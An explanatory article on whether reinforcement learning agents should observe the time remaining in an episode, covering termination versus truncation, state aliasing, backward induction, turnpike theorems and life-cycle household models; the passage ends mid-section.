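# Showing a reinforcement learning agent how much time it has left: effects on planning and strategy

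## Episodes, time limits and what the agent can see

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it reward. Researchers usually train the program in repeated runs, resetting the simulation after a set number of steps. They have to decide whether to tell the program how much of the run has passed or how much remains. This makes no difference in some tasks, but in others it changes the best course of action. Similarly, a worker needs to know how far away retirement is to plan to save early and ease off late.

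### A robot that walks for 1,000 steps

For example, a simulated walking robot might earn one point of reward for every centimetre it moves forward, and its designers might stop each run after 1,000 steps. The *agent* is the control program, and the *environment* is everything it acts on, including the robot's body, the floor and gravity. At each step the agent receives an *observation* (here the angles and speeds of the joints), picks an *action* (how hard to drive each motor), and gets back a reward and a new observation. One run, from start to reset, is an *episode*.

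The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what can happen next, and an observation often includes only part of it. For this robot, the state includes the simulator's step counter, because the episode ends when the counter reaches 1,000, but the joint angles don't reveal the count. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) describes such an environment as a stack of copies, one for each step, in which every action moves the agent to the next copy. An agent that receives only the joint angles cannot tell which copy it is in, so situations that call for different actions may look identical to it, which is called *state aliasing*. A *time feature* is an input that supplies the missing count. An agent with this input is *time-aware*, and one without it is *time-blind*.

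A *policy* is the agent's rule for turning observations into actions. Training is a search for a policy with a high *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come. Most algorithms also apply a *discount factor*, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight of a reward once for every further step of delay. From step t onwards the return is

G = R(t+1) + γ·R(t+2) + γ²·R(t+3) + …

where R(t+1) is the reward that follows the action at step t. If only the first T steps count, the sum stops at R(T). The number of steps over which reward counts is the agent's *horizon*.

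With γ at 0.99, a point of reward that arrives 100 steps from now counts about 0.37 times as much as one that arrives immediately. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) explains that discounting is equivalent to giving the agent a fixed chance, 1 − γ, of dropping into a dead state with no further reward at each step. For the robot, that chance is 1% per step. This doesn't create a countdown, because the robot can expect about 100 more steps of reward whether it has just started or has already walked for an hour.

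The *value function* gives the return the agent can expect from a given state if it follows its policy. Suppose the robot walks steadily at one centimetre per step. If reward counts forever and γ is 0.99, the value is always 100 points. If reward stops counting at step 1,000, the value is still almost exactly 100 at the start, but about 63 with 100 steps left and less than 10 with 10 steps left. The robot's joints may be in the same position at all three moments. Without discounting (γ = 1), these values differ even more, because each equals the number of steps that remain.

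Agents commonly learn these values by *bootstrapping*, which means updating the estimated value of one state from the estimated value of the next. The target for the update is the reward just received plus γ times the estimate for the next state. For the steadily walking robot, this is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. If no reward can follow, the target is just the last reward, which is 1. The learning code has to specify which of these two targets applies at step 1,000.

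### Three questions about step 1,000

People often confuse three separate questions: whether the task ends, whether the agent can tell that the end is approaching, and whether its objective counts anything that happens afterwards.

Whether a task ends depends on what the designers want. If they are entering a robot in a contest that measures the distance it covers in 1,000 steps, the task is *time-limited*, because only reward earned before a fixed end counts. If they want the robot to patrol a warehouse for as long as its motors last, the task is *time-unlimited*, even if they train it in pieces of 1,000 steps. Training in pieces exposes the agent to more varied situations through frequent resets, as Pardo and colleagues point out, and stops a half-trained agent from wandering in circles forever. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a formulation for each kind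 of task. Time-limited tasks correspond to the finite-horizon episodic problem, and time-unlimited tasks to the discounted problem with no end, whose rules and rewards stay the same at every step.

A finite sum of rewards needs no discounting, so designers of a time-limited task could set γ to 1, but Pardo and colleagues observe that they usually set it lower. At 0.99, the end of the contest has little effect on the robot's calculations until the last few hundred steps.

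Many tasks also end at no fixed time, such as when a robot falls over or reaches a door. The Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, a widely used software library for connecting agents to simulated environments, calls these indefinite-horizon tasks in its *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*. This kind of ending is visible in the state of the world. For example, a robot's joint angles reflect that it is toppling.

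Gymnasium has one signal for an ending that belongs to the task and another for a cut-off that the experimenter imposes. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) defines *termination* as an ending that depends on the state reached, typically success or failure, and *truncation* as an ending that depends on time. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* counts a time limit inherent to the task, such as the contest robot's, as termination, and requires the observation to include some form of the remaining time. Such an ending depends on time, but it also fits the paper's definition of termination once the step counter counts as part of the state.

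The learning code determines whether the objective counts rewards after an episode ends, and it can be wrong in either direction. Older versions of the library reported every ending through a single flag, "done", and put the reason in a side field that many programmers never read. Code that ignored this field would give a patrol robot a target of 1 at step 1,000, where the correct target is 100, because it would count no reward after that step. The mistake was common. In July 2022 the Farama Foundation checked the top four search results for tutorials on DQN, a standard algorithm, and only one handled the two kinds of ending correctly. Since version 0.26 the library has returned a separate flag for each kind. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) ranks this distinction as the most consequential implementation detail, because the wrong target corrupts the value estimates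 near every cut-off.

The usual fix is to bootstrap at the cut-off. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) instead extends training runs past the nominal limit until the omitted discounted reward falls below a chosen tolerance. For a robot that earns at most one point per step, with a discount factor γ of 0.99, the formula gives 459 extra steps to bring the omitted reward below one point.

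The opposite mistake, treating a real deadline as a truncation, credits the contest robot with distance it would cover after the contest ends. Towers and colleagues illustrate the difference with a racing car that has to complete a set number of laps. If the finish line counts as termination, the car may cross it in a way that would lead to a crash a moment later, because the episode ends before the crash. If the finish line counts as truncation, training favours driving as though the race continued, which is safer and slower. Gymnasium applies its standard time limit as a truncation, so designers of time-limited tasks have to change the signal to termination themselves.

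Gymnasium's standard time limit is not part of the observation, so an agent trained there does not see how much time is left unless its designers add a countdown. They can do this without changing the reward or the rules, but the countdown does not determine whether the task is time-limited. If a designer adds one to the contest robot's observation but keeps the default truncation, the robot sees the clock but still trains on an objective that extends past the time limit.

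Outside simulators too, the time limit an agent is shown can differ from the one that is enforced. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents built on language models to work on a task for a stated time, from about a minute to 60 hours. Agents could keep working past that time until they reached an undisclosed cut-off, set at twice the longest time requested for that task.

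### Elapsed time and remaining time

*Elapsed time* counts up from the start of the episode and *remaining time* counts down to its end. When every episode lasts 1,000 steps, each can be calculated from the other, since an agent that has taken 400 steps has 600 left. Pardo and colleagues note that elapsed time is enough in that case, and that an agent could count it itself.

If the contest organisers vary the limit, so that some rounds last 500 steps and others 1,000, a robot that has taken 400 steps has either 100 or 600 left. The best way to walk may differ between the two cases, but the robot can't tell them apart from elapsed time alone. It can if it receives the remaining time, or both the elapsed time and the limit, since it can subtract one from the other. Pardo and colleagues always supply remaining time for this reason. So does SB3 Contrib's *Source code for sb3_contrib.common.wrappers.time_feature*,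 part of an add-on package for a popular set of training algorithms, where a comment describes remaining time as "more general".

Gymnasium's ready-made component appends the number of steps elapsed rather than the number remaining. In a note on one setting, the documentation, the Farama Foundation's *Observation Wrappers*, describes the number as the steps remaining before truncation, but the printed examples start at 0 and count up. This error is harmless when the time limit is fixed, but a designer who varied the limit and relied on the note would give the agent the wrong quantity.

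If the organisers stop each round at random, with a 1% chance per step, the robot can't be told how much time is left because nobody knows. A discount factor of 0.99 already describes this situation.

### What a time feature looks like

For a robot or a game-playing agent, the time feature is usually one more number at the end of the observation. Gymnasium's documentation shows this with CartPole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The standard observation has four numbers, which give the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rotation speed. At the start of one episode they are roughly 0.027, −0.006, 0.036 and 0.020. The time-aware version adds a fifth number, which is 0 at the start and 1 after the first step. An episode lasts at most 500 steps, so the scaled version divides that 1 by 500 to give 0.002.

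Pardo and colleagues scale the remaining time to a number between −1 and 1. The SB3 Contrib code computes the feature as 1 minus the share of steps taken, so it falls from 1 to 0. After 400 of 1,000 steps, the walking robot would receive 0.6. A share is the same with 250 of 500 steps left as with 500 of 1,000, which matters if the limit varies. For a physical robot, Pardo and colleagues suggest using clock time instead of a step count.

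A language model takes in text, so its time feature is text as well. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko point out that such a model has no internal clock and can only infer the time from its input. In their experiments, the instructions give the requested duration once, at the end, and the agents can look up the time with a software tool. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, have pairs of language-model agents negotiate a job offer within 240, 300 or 360 seconds. In one condition, the agents are told only the total time, at the start. In the other, each message from the counterpart also opens with a line such as "137 seconds left". The researchers describe the difference in reinforcement learning terms, as whether the agent's observation includes the remaining time.

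Some limits on language models are measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, rather than in seconds. A token is the closest equivalent to a step for these models. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes how two of the company's models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, receive the token limit for a conversation at the start. After each tool use, they also receive an update showing the tokens used, the limit and the tokens remaining, such as "Token usage: 35000/200000; 165000 remaining".

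Many of Anthropic's newer models support a different mechanism, described in the company's *Task budgets* documentation. A developer sets a token budget for the whole job, and the model sees a running countdown of what remains. In one example there, the model has 100,000 tokens for a software security review. The countdown is near 95,000 after its first tool call, near 88,200 after its second, and near 81,000 when it delivers its report. The budget is advisory, so the model may overrun it. A separate setting imposes a hard limit on each response.

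These lines of text do the same job as the robot's extra number, but they get their meaning differently. To an untrained robot controller, 0.6 is one input among several, and it comes to affect the robot's gait only if training rewards the connection. The text a language model learned from contains many deadlines, so the words "137 seconds left" may change its behaviour even if it was never trained with a time limit.

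## Theory: why the best action depends on the time left

### Working backwards from the end

Suppose the walking robot can stop for one step to oil its joints, after which it covers 1.02 centimetres per step instead of 1. By stopping, it loses one centimetre. It gains almost six centimetres in return if it has 300 steps left, but less than a fifth of a centimetre if it has 10. The joints are equally dry in both cases, so the right choice depends only on the time left.

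*Backward induction* is the standard method for finding the best action in such problems. It starts at the end of the episode, where no more reward can follow, and works back one step at a time. Let V(s, k) be the highest return an agent can expect from state s with k steps left. Then

V(s, 0) = 0

V(s, k) = the maximum over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′, k−1) ]

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The best action with k steps left is the one that gives the maximum. Each line of the calculation needs only the line before it, so a 1,000-step task takes 1,000 passes. If the final state has a worth of its own, such as a bonus for finishing upright, that worth replaces the zero in the first line. Feinberg and He (2025), in *Properties of Turnpike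 Functions for Discounted Finite MDPs*, call it a terminal reward or salvage value.

Without discounting, a robot with oiled joints and k steps left will earn 1.02 × k in total. If its joints are dry, it can keep walking, which earns 1 now and leaves it dry with k − 1 steps left. It can also stop to oil them, which earns 0 now and 1.02 × (k − 1) later. Walking is better with up to 50 steps left, the two options are equal at 51, and oiling is better from 52 upwards.

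A clock helps an agent choose actions only if the agent can face the same situation with different amounts of time left. If every episode lasted 1,000 steps and a robot's joints were dry only at the start, the robot could do well without seeing the time, because "oil whenever dry" would always be right. It would make mistakes if some episodes lasted 30 steps and others 1,000.

Feinberg and He's setting illustrates a general difference between tasks with and without a time limit. In an endless discounted problem with finitely many states and actions, there is always an optimal policy that uses a single rule to map states to actions. With a fixed end, the optimal policy is a sequence of rules, one for each step. A time feature adds the remaining time to the state, which turns the sequence back into a single rule. In *Reinforcement Learning with Time*, Harada (1997) describes this as recasting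 the task as an endless one over a larger set of states, though he considers it an inefficient way to learn.

Economists use the same recursion to calculate when a household should save and how much it should work, and game theorists use it to analyze repeated games with a known last round. Pardo and colleagues observe that the need to know the time left in time-limited tasks was well established in optimal control, but that reinforcement learning researchers had largely overlooked it.

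### The Last Moment problem

Pardo and colleagues illustrate the point with a task they call the Last Moment problem. The agent starts in state A, and the episode ends after T steps. At each step it can stay in A for no reward or jump to state B and earn 1 point. Once in B, it can't leave, and it loses 1 point on every remaining step.

Backward induction solves the task quickly if there is no discounting. With one step left in A, jumping earns 1 and staying earns 0, so the agent should jump. With two steps left, jumping earns 1 and then loses 1, totalling 0. Staying is better because it leaves the agent in A with one step to go, which is worth 1. With three steps left, jumping earns −1 in total, so staying is better again. The best policy is to stay until the last step and then jump, which earns 1 however long the episode lasts.

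A time-blind agent receives the same observation at every step it spends in A. If T = 3 and it always takes the same action in A, it either jumps at once and finishes with −1 or never jumps and finishes with 0. It could also jump with some probability p at each step. It would then lose a point with probability p, by jumping on the first step, and gain a point with probability p(1−p)², by jumping on the last. A jump on the middle step breaks even. The loss is at least as likely as the gain for any p, so the agent can't do better than 0 on average.

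Randomising helps when T = 2. A jump on the first step breaks even and a jump on the second earns 1, so an agent that jumps with probability p at each step earns p(1−p) points on average, or 0.25 at p = 0.5. Pardo and colleagues describe staying in place as the best feasible policy for a time-blind agent whenever T is greater than 1. Without discounting, this is right for episodes of three steps or more. For two steps it holds only among deterministic policies, which always pick the same action for the same observation.

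The random policy still earns only a quarter of what the time-aware agent earns. More generally, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan proved in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* that when an agent can't tell certain states apart, the best random policy can beat every deterministic one by any margin, and can fall short of an agent that sees the true state by any margin.

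### What state aliasing does to learned values

Whitehead and Ballard (1991), in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, named state aliasing "perceptual aliasing" and showed that it destabilises reinforcement learning algorithms. *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* gives the example of a robot that can see only what is in front of it, but should back up only if there is a battery charger behind it. Similarly, an agent that can't observe the time left can't see the deadline that its best action depends on.

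In the Last Moment problem, the agent can't act well without knowing how much time is left. Aliasing can also impair learning in a task where the best policy doesn't require this knowledge, as Pardo and colleagues show with their Two-Goal Gridworld. The agent starts in a random cell of a grid. It earns 50 points for reaching the top-right corner and 20 for reaching the bottom-left corner. It loses 1 point for each move but nothing for staying put. The episode ends after three steps, or earlier if the agent reaches a goal.

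The researchers used *Q-learning*, a bootstrapping algorithm that keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each cell. It updates each entry from the reward received and the best estimate for the next cell. The time-blind agent had a single table, while the time-aware agent had one for each time step and learned to head for a goal if it had enough time and to stay put otherwise.

In a cell next to the 50-point goal, the single table was accurate. Moving to the goal earns 50 − 1 = 49 and ends the episode, whichever step it happens on. In cells further away, the updates conflicted. On two steps out of three, the target for a move was −1 plus the discounted value of the next cell. On the third step the episode ended, so the target was just −1. The table settled on the average:

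v(cell) = ⅔ · (−1 + γ · v(best neighbour)) + ⅓ · (−1)

With γ = 0.99, as in the experiment, this formula gives the values below. The middle column shows the correct value at the start of an episode for a cell from which the agent cannot reach the other goal.

| Moves to the 50-point goal | Correct value with three steps left | Value in the time-blind agent's table |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.0 | 49.0 |
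| 2 | 47.5 | 31.3 |
| 3 | 46.0 | 19.7 |
| 4 | 0 | 12.0 |

The last row shows the more harmful error. An agent four moves from the goal can't reach it in three steps, so its best option is to stay put and earn 0. The cell still has a value of 12 points in the table, because that estimate draws on the value of the neighbouring cell. The time-blind agent therefore sets off, is penalized for three moves and runs out of time.

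Pardo and colleagues point out that the agent can follow the best policy here from its position alone. If a goal is within three moves, it heads there, and otherwise it stays put, so it never runs out of time on the way. It needs to know the time left only in training, to learn separate values for different amounts of remaining time.

Aliasing also makes the environment appear to change as the agent learns. A time-blind agent can only interpret the time limit as a random chance of ending, and this apparent chance depends on its own behaviour. In an example from Pardo and colleagues, an agent that stays in its starting cell for the whole episode sees the episode end there on one step in T, while an agent that always leaves at once never sees it end there. Singh and colleagues show that this kind of dependence is a general feature of aliased problems. When the agent sees the full state, Q-learning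 reaches the correct values under any policy that keeps trying every action in every state, but with aliasing, the values it reaches depend on the policy used to gather experience.

*Monte Carlo* methods avoid the leak by waiting until the episode is over and using the complete return, the rewards that actually followed each action, instead of an estimate for the next state. In the gridworld, an agent that started four moves away would record a return of about −3, regardless of the neighbouring cell's value. Singh and colleagues give a similar example, in which two observations both lead to the same third observation without any reward. A reward of 2 then reliably follows in one case but not in the other. One-step bootstrapping gives both starting observations the same value, while averaging complete returns gives them different values.

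The two methods can give very different values for the steadily walking robot. Without discounting, the correct value at each step is the number of steps left, which falls from 1,000 to 1. A time-blind robot learns 500.5, the mean of those numbers, if it averages complete returns, but 1,000 if it bootstraps. In its data, one step in every thousand ends the episode, so when bootstrapping it predicts another thousand steps however long it has been walking.

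However, complete returns don't solve the Last Moment problem. With T = 3, a time-blind Monte Carlo agent can correctly estimate that jumping loses points on average and that staying earns 0. These estimates help it choose among policies that ignore the time, but no such policy can reliably collect the point available on the last step.

### When a clock is worthless

If every step has the same chance of ending the episode, as when contest organisers stop rounds at random, the agent gains nothing from knowing how much time has passed. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) expresses this with the *hazard rate*, the rate at which episodes end among those still running. The distribution of the time left is independent of the time elapsed only if the hazard rate is constant, and the value of a state and the best action in it then stay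 the same throughout the episode.

Discounting is equivalent to such a random ending, so Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, interpret γ as the probability at each step that the episode continues. In the Last Moment problem, the agent gains 1 point for jumping and then loses 1 for each further step. The expected number of further steps is γ/(1−γ), so the agent should jump at once if γ is below one half and never jump if it is above. The best action is therefore the same at every step.

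Mandal, Radanović and colleagues (2023), in *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths*, worked out what happens when the ending is random but the risk is not constant. One of their motivating cases is an online platform, where nobody knows when a particular user will leave but the lengths of visits follow a predictable distribution. If H is the random length of the episode, the expected total reward is

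P(H ≥ 1) · R(1) + P(H ≥ 2) · R(2) + P(H ≥ 3) · R(3) + …

where R(h) is the expected reward at step h if the episode gets that far. The probability of reaching a step therefore does the job of a discount weight. In the backward recursion, the constant γ gives way to the ratio P(H ≥ h+1) / P(H ≥ h), which is the chance that an episode that has reached step h will continue.

Whether elapsed time matters depends on this ratio. With a constant hazard, the ratio is γ at every step, so the agent can ignore elapsed time. With a fixed deadline, it is 1 at every step before the last and then drops to 0. For most other distributions it changes with h, and the best action may change with it. Mandal and colleagues therefore designed a learning algorithm that keeps a separate table of action values for each elapsed step, up to a point beyond which little expected reward remains. They warn against treating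 the average episode length as a fixed deadline, because this fails when a few episodes last far longer than the rest.

A version of the Last Moment problem shows that knowing the elapsed time can help an agent even when the remaining time is unknown. Suppose the episode lasts one, two or three steps with equal probability, and there is no discounting. The probability that the current step is the last is 1/3 on step 1, 1/2 on step 2 and 1 on step 3. Jumping on step 1 breaks even on average. An agent that can count its steps should wait and jump on step 2 or step 3, either of which earns 1/3 of a point on average. An agent that can't count averages 0 with any deterministic policy and about 0.13 with the best randomized one.

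An agent's estimate of the risk of ending can also fall with age. If the hazard is constant but unknown, the longer the agent survives, the more likely it is that the hazard is low. If the agent's initial uncertainty about the hazard follows an exponential distribution, its discount weights are 1/(1 + ct) for some constant c, instead of γ to the power t. This is called *hyperbolic discounting*, and Fedus and colleagues cite extensive evidence that people, monkeys, rats and pigeons discount in this way.

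Schultheis and colleagues simulated an investor who doesn't know the risk that the simulation will end. At each moment, the investor can spend its income for an immediate reward or put it in an account that pays interest from then on. The best policy was to spend at first, when the simulation might end at any moment, and start investing once the investor had survived long enough to infer that the risk was probably low. A household with a known lifespan instead saves early. With ordinary discounting, which corresponds to a known constant risk, the simulated investor's preferences did not change over time.

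An agent must track time to reverse its preferences as time passes. Fedus and colleagues trained agents to discount hyperbolically by learning values for many discount factors at once and combining them. Schultheis and colleagues object that the resulting value function and policy don't change with time, so they can't capture these reversals.

Even with a constant hazard, the clock is useless only if the rules and rewards never change and the observation includes everything else that matters. Singh and colleagues describe an endless task with two states that look identical. In the first, action A earns a reward and moves the agent to the second state, while action B loses the same amount and leaves the agent in place. In the second state, the two actions swap roles. With a reward of 1 point and γ at 0.99, an agent that sees the state earns a return of 100. An agent that sees neither the state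 nor the time gets −98 at best from always choosing the same action, and 0 on average from tossing a coin at each step. If it alternates between A and B, it gets at least 98, because it makes at most one mistake and then earns the reward at every step. To alternate, it needs to know only whether the number of elapsed steps is odd or even. The clock helps even though the task has no deadline, because it supplies information missing from the observation.

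### Far from the end

When a fixed deadline is far enough away, an agent can often act as though there were no deadline. *Turnpike theorems* make this precise. The name refers to long car journeys, where the best route follows the motorway most of the way and leaves it only near the destination.

*Turnpike Planning Horizons for a Markovian Decision Model* proved the basic result for tasks with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1. If enough steps remain, the best action now is also a best action in the endless version of the task. The smallest sufficient number of steps is called the *turnpike integer*. If it is 70, the agent needs to consider the deadline only in the last 70 steps.

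Piunovskiy (2021), in *Turnpikes and Random Walk*, gives a short proof that when enough steps are left, the best action is also optimal in the endless task. In the endless task, every suboptimal action is worse than the best one by at least some amount Δ. As the number of steps left grows, the values from backward induction approach those of the endless task. Once every value is within Δ/2 of its limit, the errors are too small to make a suboptimal action look best.

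How quickly this happens depends on the discount factor. If no single reward is larger than R, everything after the next k steps is worth at most γ^k · R / (1−γ). Together with the size of Δ, this bound gives a number of steps that is guaranteed to be enough, but it can be far more than needed. For example, with γ = 0.99, the robot with dry joints should oil at once in the endless task, but waiting one step first lowers its return by only about 0.01 points. Because Δ is so small, the bound guarantees the endless policy only when at least about 990 steps are left. Direct calculation shows that oiling is already the best choice with 71 steps left. In the Last Moment problem with the same discount factor, the deadline affects the best action only at the final step.

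Piunovskiy shows that a terminal reward doesn't change the best early actions if the deadline is far enough away and the endless task has a single best action in each state. A bonus for finishing upright would affect how the contest robot ends a long run, but not how it starts one. The theorem is less useful when two actions tie in the endless task, because one of them may be wrong for every finite number of steps left.

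The final stretch can be very long for some discount factors. *Uniform Turnpike Theorems for Finite Markov Decision Processes* proves that, in all but exceptional tasks, the turnpike integer grows without limit as the discount factor approaches certain critical values. In the endless version of the oiling task, oiling is worthwhile only if γ is above 1/1.02, or about 0.98039. A deadline changes the robot's choice in the last 70 steps at γ = 0.99, in the last 181 at 0.981 and in the last 395 at 0.9804. Close to the critical value, oiling is barely worthwhile even with unlimited time, so losing a few distant rewards is enough to make skipping it the better choice.

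The best action can also change more than once as the end approaches. Feinberg and He note that after a few passes, backward induction may arrive at the policy that is best with no time limit, then depart from it and settle on it only later. An agent with a countdown may therefore change plans several times in the final stretch.

As the time left grows, the best actions need not settle at the same speed as the values. *Discounting, Ergodicity and Convergence for Markov Decision Processes* explains that total values typically approach their no-deadline levels at a rate set by the discount factor, but that the best actions depend on *relative values*, the differences in value between states. If the deadline lowers the value of every state equally, it doesn't affect the choice between them. For example, a robot that can only walk steadily, with no option to oil its joints or take risks, never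 has a reason to change its gait, even as the value of its state falls from 100 to 1.

Without discounting (γ = 1), the best action may keep changing with the number of steps left, however large that number gets. Piunovskiy proves a turnpike theorem for this case, provided that the benefit of one more step becomes the same in every state as the number of steps left grows. Under that condition, the best actions far from the end are those with the highest average reward per step.

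The best action can depend on the exact number of steps left, even when the end is far away. Suppose an agent must choose between two jobs. One pays 2 points on every other step, starting with the first. The other pays 1 point on every step, plus half a point for signing up. Both average 1 point per step over the long run. With 999 steps left, the first job pays 1,000 points and the second pays 999.5. With 1,000 steps left, the first still pays 1,000, but the second pays 1,000.5. The first job is better whenever the number of steps left is odd and the second whenever it is even, so the agent needs an exact countdown from the start.

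### How the discount factor and the time left combine

The discount factor, γ, limits how far ahead an agent plans, as the deadline does, but gradually rather than abruptly. Fedus and colleagues say that γ sets an *effective horizon*, and that the agent neglects rewards far beyond it. At γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps away has a weight of 0.0066, so the agent would choose 0.01 points now over 1 point then. At γ = 0.999 the weight is 0.61, and at γ = 1 the reward keeps its full weight.

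The sum of the weights on the remaining steps measures the combined effect of the two limits. For k steps, it is (1 − γ^k) / (1 − γ), or k if γ = 1. This sum is also the value of walking steadily at 1 point per step.

| Steps left | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 632 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 99 | 394 | 500 |
| 100 | 63 | 95 | 100 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 10 | 10 |

At γ = 0.99, the sum hardly changes between 1,000 and 500 steps left, so an agent with a countdown has little reason to act differently over that half of the episode unless two options are almost equally good. At γ = 1, the sum halves over the same period, so the countdown can matter from the start. In the last 10 steps, the deadline affects the best action much more than the discount factor, which makes almost no difference.

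A clock therefore can't make up for a discount factor that is too low. Suppose oiling raises the robot's speed by 1% instead of 2%. In a 1,000-step contest, a robot that oils on the first step covers about 1,009 centimetres, compared with 1,000 for one that never stops. An agent trained with γ at 0.99 would still never choose to oil, even with a perfect countdown, because at that discount factor the extra speed is worth just under 1 point and stopping to oil loses exactly 1. Its designers would have to raise γ to gain the extra distance. But hiding the time does more harm when γ is higher, because the correct values for one position of the joints vary more over the episode and an agent that can't see the time has to use a single estimate for all of them.

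## Simulated households: saving early and working less late

Economists use *life-cycle models* to study planning for a known end. In these models, a household decides how much to work, spend and save in each period until it dies. The household's age is its elapsed time, and the years it has left are its remaining time. If the model is small enough, researchers can solve it exactly and compare the solution with what a trained agent does.

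### A life of four periods

Suppose a household lives for four periods. It starts with no wealth and gains nothing from money left over at the end. In each period it chooses its hours of work, n, and its consumption, c, and receives a reward, which economists call *utility*, of

ln(c) − n²/2

Each extra unit of consumption adds less utility than the one before, and each extra unit of work reduces utility by more. The wage is 1 per unit of work. Savings earn 10% interest per period, and the household can borrow at the same rate. The discount factor β is 1, so all four periods count equally.

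A unit of money in the first period grows to 1.1 units in the second and 1.331 in the fourth. To compare money from different periods, the household divides each amount by the interest it could have earned since the first period. Over its whole life, its earnings must cover its consumption:

n₁ + n₂/1.1 + n₃/1.1² + n₄/1.1³ = c₁ + c₂/1.1 + c₃/1.1² + c₄/1.1³

Let λ be the utility the household would gain from one more unit of money in the first period. A unit in period t is worth less, λ/1.1^(t−1), because a smaller sum set aside in the first period would provide it. In the best plan, the last unit of consumption adds exactly this much utility and the last unit of work costs exactly this much. If either differed, the household could do better by shifting some work or spending to another period. The last unit of consumption adds 1/c and the last unit of work costs n, so

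1/c_t = n_t = λ / 1.1^(t−1)

Hours therefore shrink by a factor of 1.1 each period, and consumption grows by the same factor. With these expressions, the left side of the budget becomes 3.074 × λ and the right side becomes 4/λ. Hence λ² = 4/3.074 and λ = 1.141, which gives the full plan:

| Period | Hours | Consumption | Wealth carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.141 | 0.877 | 0.264 |
| 2 | 1.037 | 0.964 | 0.363 |
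| 3 | 0.943 | 1.061 | 0.282 |
| 4 | 0.857 | 1.167 | 0 |

The household works hardest at the start because early pay has the longest time to earn interest. It saves for two periods, starts to draw on its savings in the third and spends the rest in the fourth.

If the household had to choose the same hours and consumption in every period, it would set both to 1 and never save. The plan in the table improves on this by the equivalent of 1.1% more consumption in every period. The gain is small because the life is short. Over 40 periods at 4% interest, still with β = 1, hours would fall from 1.78 in the first period to 0.38 in the last, and the gain would be equivalent to 21% more consumption.

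### What the clock adds

The household carries 0.264 into period 2 and 0.282 into period 4. These amounts are nearly equal, but the household should add to its savings in period 2 and spend everything in period 4. The table below gives the best choices for a household with 0.3 in hand, including interest, in each period.

| Periods left | Hours | Consumption | Wealth carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|
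| 4 | 1.093 | 0.915 | 0.478 |
| 3 | 1.035 | 0.966 | 0.369 |
| 2 | 0.968 | 1.034 | 0.234 |
| 1 | 0.861 | 1.161 | 0 |

The household loses more by mistaking the last period for an earlier one than by making the opposite mistake. If it reached period 4 on the best plan and then acted as though three periods remained, it would leave 0.375 unspent, which is as bad as losing 30% of that period's consumption. Treating period 2 as the last is only as bad as losing about 5% of one period's consumption, provided the household plans correctly from then on, and in that case it can still recover by working more.

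In this simple world, the household could work out the period from its exact wealth, without a clock, because it enters the four periods with different amounts: 0, 0.264, 0.363 and 0.282. But it would need a rule that saves at 0.264 and spends everything at 0.282, which is a very abrupt change for a neural network to learn.

Wealth is no longer a reliable substitute for age once income is uncertain. If the household unexpectedly receives about 0.025 in period 1, it enters period 2 with 0.282, the balance it would otherwise have in period 4. With random shocks in every period, a household can reach the same balance at many ages. If it can't observe its age, it faces state aliasing, and no rule based on wealth alone can be right every time.

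### When the pattern changes

For any discount factor β, interest rate r and wage w, the same reasoning gives

c_(t+1) / c_t = β(1 + r)

n_(t+1) / n_t = (w_(t+1) / w_t) / (β(1 + r))

With a constant wage, hours fall and consumption rises over time only if β(1 + r) is greater than 1. In the example it is 1.1. If it is exactly 1, a household that starts with nothing works and consumes the same amount throughout, so it does not need to know how much time is left.

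The pattern reverses when the product of β and the gross interest rate is below 1. With β = 0.85 and 10% interest, the product is 0.935, and the household borrows at the start and works more later to repay the debt. Over the four periods, its hours rise from 0.911 to 1.115 and its consumption falls from 1.097 to 0.897. If it can't borrow, its best plan is to set hours and consumption to 1 in every period, so knowing how much time is left again doesn't help.

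Even then, an uncertain income gives the household a reason to save. *Reinforcement Learning and Consumption-Savings Behavior* (2025) models a household that moves at random between employment and unemployment, with β(1 + r) below 1. A fully informed household in that model saves only to protect its consumption against bad luck, a motive that doesn't depend on an approaching end.

An uncertain lifespan has the same effect as a lower β. If the four-period household has a 15% chance of dying after each of the first three periods and lenders still charge 10%, its best plan is the same as the one for β = 0.85. If the risk of death instead rises with age, consumption can grow in youth and shrink in old age. At 10% interest and β = 1, consumption starts to shrink when the risk passes about 9% per period.

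A household that wants to leave money to heirs does not spend down its savings at the end. Suppose it values a bequest b at ln(b), as much as consuming b in one more period. Its hours still fall, from 1.275 to 0.958, and its consumption still rises, from 0.784 to 1.044, but its wealth grows in every period and it leaves a bequest of 1.044.

Expecting a wage cut can lead a household to save early, even when savings earn no interest. Researchers have tested a trained agent on this case.

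### A trained household with an exact answer

Hill, Bardoscia and Turrell (2021), in *Solving Heterogeneous General Equilibrium Economic Models with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a household that lives for 20 periods. Its wage is 1 for the first ten periods and 0.5 for the last ten, and it knows this in advance. Interest is zero, β is 0.97, and the household must finish with no savings or debts. It buys two goods, and its utility in each period is

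ln(c₁) + ln(c₂) − θn²/2

where c₁ and c₂ are now the amounts of the two goods and θ sets how unpleasant work is.

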